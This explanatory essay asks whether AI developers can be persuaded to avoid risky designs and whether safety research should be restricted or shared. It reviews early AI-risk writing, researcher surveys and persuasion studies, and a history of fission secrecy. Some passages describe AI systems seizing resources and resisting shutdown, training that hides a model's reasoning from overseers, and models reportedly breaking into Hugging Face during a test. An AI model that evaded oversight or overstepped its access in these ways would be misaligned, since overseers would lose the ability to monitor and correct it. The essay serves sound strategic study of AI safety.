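# Can AI developers be persuaded to avoid risky designs, and should safety research be restricted or spread widely?

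## What are the two questions, and how are they connected?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including harm its makers never intended. Many people in the field worry most about systems far more capable than people, which they think could endanger humanity as a whole. Most of them do not build such systems themselves. The people and organisations that build powerful AI, or intend to, are called developers, whether they are companies the size of Google or lone programmers with ambitious plans. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable models of their time.

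That division of labour raises two practical questions. Can anyone persuade developers to avoid dangerous designs, including developers who have never engaged with safety? And should safety research stay with a few trusted groups, or should many groups do it and publish what they find? The questions are connected because a researcher who wants developers to build differently has to share information with them, and that information may also reach careless developers.

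### Why some designs worry people more than others

A risky design is a way of building or training an AI that makes serious harm more likely than an available alternative would. Suppose a bank can choose between a system that drafts payments for a clerk to approve and one that sends them itself. The second is faster, but nobody can catch its mistakes before the money leaves. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) see the same problem on a larger scale with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of domains. As machines come to act faster than people can intervene, people have to rely on the machines to choose well. Fast automated trading had already contributed to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010.

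Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe a more theoretical worry, taken from Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Extra resources help with nearly any goal, and a system that is switched off achieves nothing. So a system that pursues goals on its own initiative will tend to gather resources and protect itself, even without malice. It is also hard to specify a goal that makes this harmless. A machine built to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible might alter their brains to make them want things that are easy to supply.

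A design can be risky because of how a model is trained, as well as what it is for. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. A person can read this text and sometimes spot a bad plan. By the definition above, a training method that improved the answers but hid the reasoning would be a risky design.

The safer choice usually has a safety cost (often called the alignment tax), which is the performance, money or time a developer gives up by making it. In the bank's case, this is the clerk's wages and the delay. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that restraints on an AGI make it less useful to its creators, and so make it less likely that every creator will impose them. The old proposal to build only "tool AI", which answers questions and leaves people to act, has this problem from the start.

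Developers could agree to accept the drawbacks of safer designs together. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people enforce through approval and blame rather than law, such as an understanding among labs that nobody trains a model to hide its reasoning. A holdout is a developer who uses a design after the others have agreed to avoid it, like a lab that trains a model to hide its reasoning anyway. How much a holdout matters was already a central question in early writing on AI risk.

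### Everyone, a majority, or one group

Yudkowsky (2008), a co-founder of the non-profit Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. Some need everybody, so one defector or a small group can wreck them. Yudkowsky thought these unworkable, though people kept proposing them. Others need a majority of a parliament, an electorate or the member states of the United Nations. These sometimes succeed after decades of effort, but the many movements that failed get little space in history books. Local strategies need enough will, talent and money in one place to get a particular task done. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but much easier than changing world politics.

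On this account, which kind of strategy can work depends on facts about AI that are outside anyone's control. A majority strategy makes sense if many safe AIs can protect people against a few unsafe ones, and if the first powerful AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself. Researchers would then learn from each other's successes, and a law might even require them to publish their safety methods. If the first AI past some threshold can cause a catastrophe by itself, a majority strategy is not enough, because a single developer outside the majority could build that AI. Avoiding catastrophe then depends on whether the first developer to pass the threshold has built its AI safely.

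Yudkowsky's chapter leans towards this harsher picture, using an analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on how many further fissions each fission caused on average. Below one, it dies away. At 1.0006, the figure in Fermi's run, its intensity doubled every two minutes. Although the physicists had added material slowly and steadily, the reactor's behaviour changed at a definite point. Yudkowsky suspected that an AI able to improve itself could cross a similar line, where each improvement leads on average to slightly more than one further improvement, and that its abilities might then rise sharply. He admitted that he had no well-tested theory for calculating this. He planned for it partly out of caution, because a design that stays safe through a sudden jump should also cope with slow growth, but not the other way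 round.

He also described a case in which safety would require every AI developer to cooperate. In this case, a single AI could destroy humanity whatever the safe AIs did, and no AI would be strong enough to stop people from building more. People would keep building AIs until one destroyed humanity. Yudkowsky was glad that he thought this case unlikely, because he saw no way to survive it.

The chapter's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons has aged less well. It argues that AI requires no scarce material like enriched uranium, since computers are everywhere and only knowledge is missing. On that view, every published insight would lower the only barrier. But knowledge is one of several barriers. Frontier labs now train their models in huge data centres full of specialised chips, and Sotala and Yampolskiy had already noted an argument by the writer Gwern Branwen that chip production depends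 on a small number of expensive factories, which governments could regulate.

Barriers to AI capabilities also fall through diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to others. For example, a rival lab might reproduce a new coding skill months after it first appears. Open-weight models speed up diffusion because their developers publish the trained parameters, which anyone with enough hardware can run and modify. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released many such models. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that if AI systems skilled at hacking or virology spread widely, rogue actors could more easily cause a catastrophe.

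### The questions of 2012

By 2012 the Singularity Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, was trying to turn these worries into a research programme. His *AI Risk & Opportunity: Questions We Want Answered* (2012) lists 25 items. Several concern developers: how to reduce the risk of an arms race, how safety researchers should deal with companies and governments, and whether some kinds of AI research lower the risk while others raise it. Another is which open problems are safe to discuss at all. Muehlhauser was thinking of information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information, such as the recipe for a nerve gas. He thought research on AI risk might produce some, and that even strategic questions, including those about government intervention, might be unwise to discuss.

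In another post that year, *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, Muehlhauser proposed talking directly to the people doing the work. He suggested conversations, introductory papers, and a study of scientists who had turned away from dangerous research, to learn what had moved them. One reader thought the institute would do harm, because experts who caught it misusing technical ideas would dismiss the whole subject of safety as crankery. Another advised starting with the few AI researchers who already sympathised, and asking them how to reach the rest. Neither reader had evidence, and Muehlhauser had none at that stage either.

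Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey is the fullest account of the proposals made by then. They divide the responses into actions by society, external constraints on an AGI, and designs that make it safe from within. The social proposals include doing nothing, regulating the technology, enhancing human abilities, and giving up AGI altogether. They reject giving it up as not viable, since they know of no general-purpose technology like AGI that humanity has abandoned for good. They support regulation, with some hesitation about its form, but warn that it may fail if people working in the field privately regard the rules as a nuisance and the fears as overblown. Effective regulation would then depend on persuading working developers, a much larger group, as well as governments.

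The survey also shows how early the disagreement over openness began. Ben Goertzel and Bill Hibbard wanted AGI development to be open-source. Grant Wilson wanted an international treaty with, among other safeguards, oversight of scientific publications. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described a position between these, which they called differential intellectual progress. It means advancing the work that reduces risk faster than the work that increases it. But as Sotala and Yampolskiy say, nobody can reliably tell which work does which. For example, better communication networks might give a dangerous AGI more machines to seize, or might be harder to attack.

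### Putting the questions together

Restriction means keeping safety research, or its results, within a small number of trusted groups, as when a lab shares a new testing method with only two partners. Diversification means spreading the research over many independent groups and approaches, as when a funder pays twenty university teams to try different ideas. Which looks more sensible depends on whether developers can be persuaded to avoid risky designs and how much safety research helps people build dangerous systems.

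| | Safety research is of little use for building dangerous systems | Safety research is of real use for building dangerous systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers will listen** | Spread it. Each developer who learns of a safer design may adopt it, and little danger travels with the news. | Disputed. Developers need the findings in order to change course, but the same findings help anyone who ignores the warning. |
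| **Developers will not listen** | Disputed. Publishing does little harm, but the people who most need the research may never use it. | Restrict it. Publication helps the careless and converts nobody. |

Hardly anyone quarrels with the advice in the top left or the bottom right. The argument is over the other two cells.

If developers ignore safety, publishing research that is harmless to share may achieve little, and the effort might do more good inside a group that expects to build the first powerful system itself. The alternative is to make safety measures so easy to adopt that developers hardly need persuading. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest something similar for confinement, the practice of running an AGI in a closed environment with limited access to the outside world. They would like ready-made confinement software that is cheap and easy to install, because a team that built AGI unexpectedly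 might have invested nothing in security. They reasonably worry that such a team would install the software and think it had done enough.

The choice is harder when developers do listen but the research is dangerous to share. The comments under Muehlhauser's introduction to the series, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, include an early example of this dispute. A commenter from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, saw little advantage in restricting most topics because so much was already in print. The commenter wanted to give developers any information that would make their systems safer, and hoped to steer them towards "oracles", AIs that only answer questions. The reply was that knowledge of how to build an oracle would spread, and that somebody would then contain one badly or deliberately convert it into a system that acts by itself. On this view, explaining how to build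 the safe design also reveals most of how to build the dangerous one.

Even a bare warning may carry information. A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a 2025 discussion of MIRI's early plans, thought it at least plausible that years of loud warnings had brought powerful AI closer by advertising how important it would be, and had also helped create the field of alignment. The commenter had mixed feelings about this tradeoff but still leaned towards telling people when their lives are at risk.

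The table is a simplification. Some developers listen and others do not, and some safety research is more useful to reckless developers than other safety research is. Yudkowsky's classification helps determine which row applies. Persuading ninety developers in a hundred puts the world in the top row if a majority is enough, but leaves it in or very near the bottom row if one holdout can cause the catastrophe.

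### Stopping and building differently

Persuading developers can mean asking them to stop or asking them to continue with a safer design. *Publish AI Research Guidelines*, a short proposal for the Singularity Institute to publish recommendations on which lines of research to pursue, rests on the guess that researchers will change direction much more readily than they will quit. That seems right as far as incentives go, because researchers who change direction give up only what the safer design requires, rather than the whole project. The proposal leaves open whether the recommendations should name the especially dangerous lines of research, which is a small example of the information hazard problem.

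Redirection also has critics. In the exchange about oracles, the Oxford commenter said that just getting AGI researchers to admit there might be a safety issue was over 90 per cent of the battle. An opponent answered that guidelines could make matters worse, because a researcher who believes that following the oracle rules is enough to ensure safety has lost the best reason not to build an AGI at all.

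The two requests also require different things from safety research. One can ask a developer to stop by describing the danger and withholding the technical details, but asking for a different design requires having one and explaining it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, wrote that MIRI favoured research over attempts to stop "bad" actors because no one knew how to build a self-modifying AI with known, stable preferences. Even a well-meaning developer therefore had no safe design to switch to. The need to offer developers an alternative is a reason to share safety research, but more detailed help also gives more usable material to developers who refuse to change course.

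### Who the developers are

In 2012 Muehlhauser could name the people to approach, such as Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT; Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who wanted to simulate the brain; and Shane Legg, who had co-founded the small London company DeepMind two years before. Goertzel had an open-source project, OpenCog. The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, also belonged on the list. MIRI (2024) says its founders set out in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, and turned to the alignment problem around 2003. After that change, the institute still planned to build a safe version itself. One reader of Muehlhauser's outreach proposal thought Google was much more likely than the institute to build smarter-than-human AI.

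In late 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic make the strongest public models, and Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI are also building them. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are some months behind and publish many of their models' weights. Talking to one researcher no longer settles what any of these companies will build, because executives, investors and governments also influence the decision. Many people outside these companies also download and modify open-weight models, and nobody has a list of who they are.

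## What do AI developers believe about the danger, and what changes their minds?

Most of the evidence about developers' beliefs comes from surveys of people who publish AI research, most of whom work at universities. Staff at the frontier labs publish less and are harder to reach, so the evidence about them consists mainly of interviews, resignations and public statements. There is even less evidence about Chinese developers and the many people who build on open-weight models.

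### What published researchers believe

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run the longest series of surveys. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Grace's team writes individually to every author it can find from the leading publication venues (two at first, six since 2023). Its best-known question asks how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, puts the 2024 median at 10 per cent. The team collected those answers in December 2024 and published them only in September 2026, so the latest round is two years old.

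Other surveys ask different questions. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked authors of AI preprints in the summer of 2024 to name their greatest worry in their own words. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed mostly authors from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The newest figures come from October 2026, when the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 authors of AI papers. Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives many of the results.

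| Survey | Sample | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 round, via Portfolio | 1,580 authors; about 10% of 19,874 invitations brought a reply | How likely is extinction or similar disempowerment? | Median 10%, mean 18%; 51% of respondents gave 10% or more |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors, 4.3% of the 99,516 invited | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% named existential risk, 4% alignment and control |
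| Field | 111 experts, about 10% of the 1,090 emailed | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |
| Cybernews, via Playtech | 103 authors | Could self-improving AI plausibly be a major risk to humanity within five years? | 30% very plausible, 33% somewhat, 8% not at all |

People can think a disaster fairly likely and still worry more about something else, so a median probability of 10 per cent is compatible with a 3 per cent share of top worries. But anyone who seriously expected a one-in-ten chance of human extinction would presumably not name fake videos as their main concern. Many researchers probably give the 10 per cent figure when asked and seldom think about it otherwise. The AI Impacts data show a similar pattern. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent of respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI spreading false information,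 compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

The two teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability of extinction treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the O'Donovan survey had a far lower response rate than the 15 per cent AI Impacts achieved in 2023, and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Both complaints seem fair. A survey can't measure how many people take a danger seriously if it lets them give only one worry, but mentioning extinction suggests the idea to people who might never have raised it.

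Some researchers refused to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the 2023 questions because he thought many of them assumed an "AI-doomer" outlook. If many sceptics did the same, the published median would be too high. AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95 per cent of the people who answered one question reached the end. It also found that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5 per cent. That largely rules out the possibility that worried people dominated the survey, but it also suggests that many respondents gave their estimates without much conviction.

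Support for safety research has grown over the same period. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 47 per cent of surveyed researchers wanted the field to give safety a higher priority in 2016, and 68 per cent did in a 2019 survey of 524 researchers. In December 2024, 72 per cent wanted more safety research, though the samples and wording differ. Researchers are split on slowing down. When Grace's team asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. In what appears to be the Cybernews survey, more than half wanted to slow or stop frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Opinion may well have moved since 2024, but this survey cannot establish that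 because it had 103 respondents and asked a different question.

### Inside the frontier labs

Grace's team thinks its sample probably contains too few frontier lab staff, because frontier labs publish less and less at the venues where the team found its respondents. Field did separate industry from academia, but had only about 18 industry respondents, from companies of any kind. These respondents leaned slightly towards agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 on a scale where 5 means strong agreement. Academics averaged 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57.

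No representative survey of frontier lab staff seems to exist. The nearest substitute is a set of filmed interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article in SMARTmania, reports that Palisade filmed 22 people and had released 12 of the interviews. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at roughly 50 per cent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more, and called that absurdly high. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote that the chance of extinction within a decade was above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic,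 warning that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future.

Most of these interviewees work on safety. Palisade found them through its own contacts and admits that safety teams are over-represented. Their colleagues who make training runs cheaper or sell the product to banks may think quite differently, but nobody has surveyed them systematically. In July 2026, more than 1,000 lab employees signed a petition for a way to slow AI development, which suggests that concern extends beyond the safety teams. However, signing doesn't show how likely a person thinks the danger is, and there is no count in the petition of those who declined to sign.

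Lab leaders have also estimated the danger. Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that Elon Musk has put the chance of AI destroying humanity as high as 20 per cent, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because Amodei's phrase could include outcomes less severe than extinction.

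Critics have long suspected that such warnings are marketing, because saying a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. One of Palisade's interviewees, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary. But the theory fits executives better than employees. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to give his warning, and he accused the company of playing down the power of what it was building.

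### China and open-weight developers

There is much less evidence about Chinese developers, and the sources here don't show what engineers at DeepSeek or Moonshot believe. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) found that an influential minority of Chinese scholars had voiced concern about existential risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects worried statements by Chinese scientists and officials, but MIRI campaigns for international limits on AI and chose the statements to encourage its readers.

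Surveys offer only slightly more direct evidence of what Chinese developers believe. In April 2024, Corvino and Li questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, from which Chinese labs recruit heavily (*How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, 2024). Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5 per cent disagreed. Students who expect more good than harm may still worry about the risks. AI Impacts found in 2023 that researchers with a first degree from Asia replied less often than others but gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. However, that group covers a whole continent, and many of its members now work elsewhere. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, which was in English, only 8 per cent of the respondents who gave their country worked in China.

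People who download and modify open-weight models are even harder to study. AI Impacts can list everyone who published at six venues, but no comparable list exists of people who fine-tune models at home or in small companies, and many of them never write a paper. They are also the developers least likely to hear a safety message sent through conferences and lab management.

### How much do they know about the arguments?

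Developers might reject the case for concern, or they might never have heard it. Field tried to tell these apart by asking people how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the usual name for Omohundro and Bostrom's worry about systems that gather resources and protect themselves. Of those who answered, 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Another was scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and 58 per cent were equally unfamiliar with that. A third had little or no acquaintance with the alignment problem itself. (The paper's abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. According to the detailed results, 21 per cent is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

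The experts' answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can switch off, thought catastrophic risks were overstated and wanted AGI sooner. The other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own and wanted more caution. Experts who were familiar with safety research tended to be more cautious. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field concludes that much of the scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research.

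The data only weakly support that conclusion, though it is hopeful for anyone who wants to persuade developers. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Roughly ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship in which Field also took part. They know the vocabulary and work on these risks professionally, which may explain part of the correlation. Worry may also lead people to read about instrumental convergence, rather than the reading causing the worry.

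### Direct tests of persuasion

In 2022 Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, tried something close to what Muehlhauser had proposed ten years earlier. Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, presented the standard arguments for existential risk and recorded their responses. When Gates followed up five to six months later, about half said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work, according to a 2023 analysis by Maheen Shermohammed and Gates. This is a striking result for a single conversation, but there was no comparison group, the researchers were reporting their own conduct to the person who had tried to influence it, and the new actions at work could be minor.

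Gates and Collin Burns, a machine learning researcher, also ran a pilot study of which introductory readings 28 machine learning researchers found compelling. The participants preferred pieces aimed at their own field, which tended to be written by machine learning researchers and were more technical and less philosophical than the others. This is useful for choosing what to send to a colleague, but a researcher who likes an article won't necessarily change a design because of it.

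Field ran the more formal experiment, in which participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading a short passage. Each participant was randomly assigned one of four texts. Three were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook; Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*; and part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of where AI might soon lead. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing misuse, served as a baseline because it did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance.

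A null result was likely. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text if they divided evenly, so only a large shift would have been detectable. The passages also took less than five minutes to read. Gates's interviews gave people time to raise objections and hear answers, which may be why they seem to have had more effect. Alternatively, the interviews may have lacked a control group that would have shown a smaller effect. Field did not check opinions again later or measure behavior.

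A newer study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), compares opinions before and after an event at Harvard. The study acknowledges that the audience was self-selected. Before the event, attendees already put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 per cent on average, so we can learn little from them about sceptical engineers.

### Rules, incentives and motives

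Argument is only one way to influence developers. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) divides the options into extrinsic and intrinsic measures. Extrinsic measures work from outside, through constraints such as a ban on certain designs or incentives such as funding for better ones. They are based on the assumption that developers would otherwise choose badly, so they generally require some way to check compliance and punish breaches. Intrinsic measures are meant to make developers want the safer design. They include building norms that favour it, finding messengers whom developers respect, framing the message to appeal to them, and stigmatising careless work.

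Baum's main point is that outside pressure also changes what people want. Laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs mostly work because owners broadly accept them, even though hardly anyone enforces them. A ban on flag burning might lead to more burning, since it would turn the act into a protest against censorship. Engineers could likewise accept or resist a rule for AI labs. Those who already dislike training a model to hide its reasoning could point to a rule against it when a manager asks for faster results. But if they thought the rule was written by officials who didn't understand machine learning, they might look for clever ways around it.

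Penalties can also weaken an existing motive to behave well. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied day-care centres in Haifa that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw lateness as a service they were paying for, and they kept coming late after the centres dropped the fine. By analogy, a lab that pays a modest penalty for skipping a safety test might stop feeling that it has done anything wrong.

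Baum borrows examples from other fields because there had been little research on promoting beneficial AI. This is a weakness, since a frontier lab has far more money at stake than people in those examples, such as dog owners. But his division of measures into two kinds still helps show what different proposals rely on. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies to be most responsible for dealing with AI risks. Holding all of them responsible in effect calls for both kinds of measure.

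### When warnings misfire

One reply to Muehlhauser's 2012 outreach proposal predicted that clumsy technical arguments from outsiders would make the whole subject look like crankery. Field's participants give this some support. Asked what was wrong with the passage they had read, one complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another compared its extrapolations unfavorably to those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Russell's excerpt got the best reception of the four excerpts. Together with the preferences that Gates and Burns found, these reactions suggest that the messenger and the technical quality matter, as Baum would expect, but not that advocates should have kept quiet. Since 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, have taken up the warning, and most of Field's respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned.

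Some developers knew the arguments well and rejected them, which makes them harder to persuade. Ben Goertzel, who had been director of research at the Singularity Institute, wrote a 2010 blog post called *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He said that nobody had set out a rigorous argument that building AGI would probably end the human race. He accepted that a mind picked at random from all possible minds might well be dangerous, but said that developers do not pick at random. He also doubted that an AI would leap far beyond people before it had visibly reached human level. He thought it sensible to build early AGI systems and learn about safety from them, because a theory that guaranteed safety in advance was probably out of reach.

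Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University who was building a general reasoning system called NARS, reached a similar position for a different reason. In a dialogue with Muehlhauser published in 2012, Wang argued that an adaptive system's goals depend on its experience as well as its initial design. He concluded that designers cannot settle its behaviour beforehand and have to educate it somewhat as parents educate a child. The usual reply is that evolution has prepared children's brains to learn kindness, and an AI given the same lessons might draw quite different conclusions.

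Later events have partly supported Goertzel and Wang but have not settled the dispute. Frontier labs learn about safety largely from the systems they build, and a modern model gets most of its behaviour from training. But that training has also produced behaviour its developers neither wanted nor foresaw. More information would probably not have changed either man's mind in 2012, since the dispute was about how intelligence works and when safety research becomes possible. Their views were not unusual. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which half the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up technological progress, was unlikely to be broadly correct. Only 29 per cent thought it likely.

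The most uncomfortable objection is that the warnings got developers' attention but encouraged them to build advanced AI. Shane Legg took an early interest in the Singularity Institute's ideas, and DeepMind's founders met their early investor Peter Thiel through the institute's 2010 conference. Musk and Sam Altman both publicly recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* before helping to found OpenAI in 2015. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, partly over safety, and in 2021 started another company to build frontier models. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", and credited him with helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

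Altman was needling a critic, so his compliment should be discounted somewhat. It is also hard to know what would have happened without the warnings. Neural networks were becoming commercially valuable by 2012, and Google and Facebook had every reason to develop them even if no one had warned about extinction. Defenders of the advocacy can add that it gave the labs founders and employees who take the danger seriously, including some of those now speaking out. Even so, the warnings probably caused at least some of these companies to be founded sooner. The message that attracted founders was that AI would be immensely powerful and that much would depend on who built it first, which can make an ambitious person want to build it. A warning about a particular training method has much less of that appeal, which is a reason to prefer specific advice when talking to developers.

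### Incidents, arguments and conduct

The median probability that AI Impacts' respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5 per cent between 2016 and 2023, despite the many books, talks and open letters on the subject in those years. Their forecasts of AI progress changed more. In 2016 they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey and to 2047 a year later, according to Portfolio. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys, in November 2022. Adding four venues to the sample may have contributed to the shift, but seeing a capable system seems to have changed more minds about progress than any essay had.

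It is less clear whether a frightening incident does the same for beliefs about danger. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg: Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, says the people predicting catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of two years, until OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Within weeks, Coxon resigned, Altman told staff he was open to slowing down, and Amodei publicly called for a slowdown. Ghaffary quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit, as saying he now sees a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

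But Christiano had already worked on these risks for years, so he was not a new convert. OpenAI also released a much stronger model that September, so growing capabilities could explain some of the alarm. The median in the AI Impacts survey had doubled between 2023 and 2024 without any incident on that scale. Most likely, arguments and incidents work together. An engineer may see a break-in as a badly configured test rather than a warning unless they have heard why a system might take resources it was never given.

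Even a developer who is fully persuaded of the danger may keep building. Musk and Amodei have discussed the chance of disaster for years while running companies that compete to make stronger models. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the researchers they surveyed thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, so many of them may see no conflict between worrying about AI and continuing to work on it. Those who do see a conflict can reach opposite decisions from the same fear. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Irving thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate, and that any of them could simply stop.

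## Have scientists in other fields been talked out of dangerous work?

Physicists and biologists argued about holding back dangerous work decades before the AI labs existed. In 2012, the Singularity Institute planned a study of scientists who stopped researching a topic once they saw it might be dangerous, or who left research for advocacy or ethics out of the same worry. *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* gives three cases found early on. Michael Michaud resigned from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, partly because he worried about the safety of contacting aliens. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, before the war ended. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, took part in a moratorium on a new kind of genetic engineering.

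Michaud and Rotblat changed their own careers, but the work went on without them. Berg helped pause a whole field, which is much closer to what someone worried about AI developers would want. The institute, by then called MIRI, later published longer studies by Katja Grace of two attempts at such restraint, one in nuclear physics and one in Berg's field.

### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began to worry about nuclear explosives before anyone knew how to make one. He had in mind a chain reaction in which each neutron releases more than one new neutron, as later happened in Enrico Fermi's reactor. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, recounts that in 1935 Szilard wanted nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries to share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic.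 They correctly thought his proposed reaction was unworkable, and his patents made them suspect that he was after money. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian, says that people who took Szilard for a kind of crank at the time were perhaps right on the evidence they had.

In January 1939 news reached New York that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Szilard asked Fermi, then the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being careful, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and taking precautions.

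Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on fission. It was an odd request, since he mainly explained that a cable about secrecy might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris on other business and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

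By then Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had found the same thing. They estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold back the group's papers. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to wait. When the French paper appeared, he felt there was nothing left to hide. Szilard replied that the crucial number, neutrons per fission, was still unpublished. He also thought Joliot-Curie would have to give in if the Americans held firm, because they could read his results but he couldn't read theirs.

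The plan that Szilard and his friends cabled to Paris on 31 March was quite well designed. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr doubted both that fission could cause a devastating explosion and that secrecy would work, but he went along too, leaving only the French to be persuaded.

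Joliot-Curie refused in early April. Weart reconstructs his team's reasons from what its members later recalled:

- Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle.
- The team expected nuclear power long before a bomb, and needed to be first with its discoveries to raise money for it.
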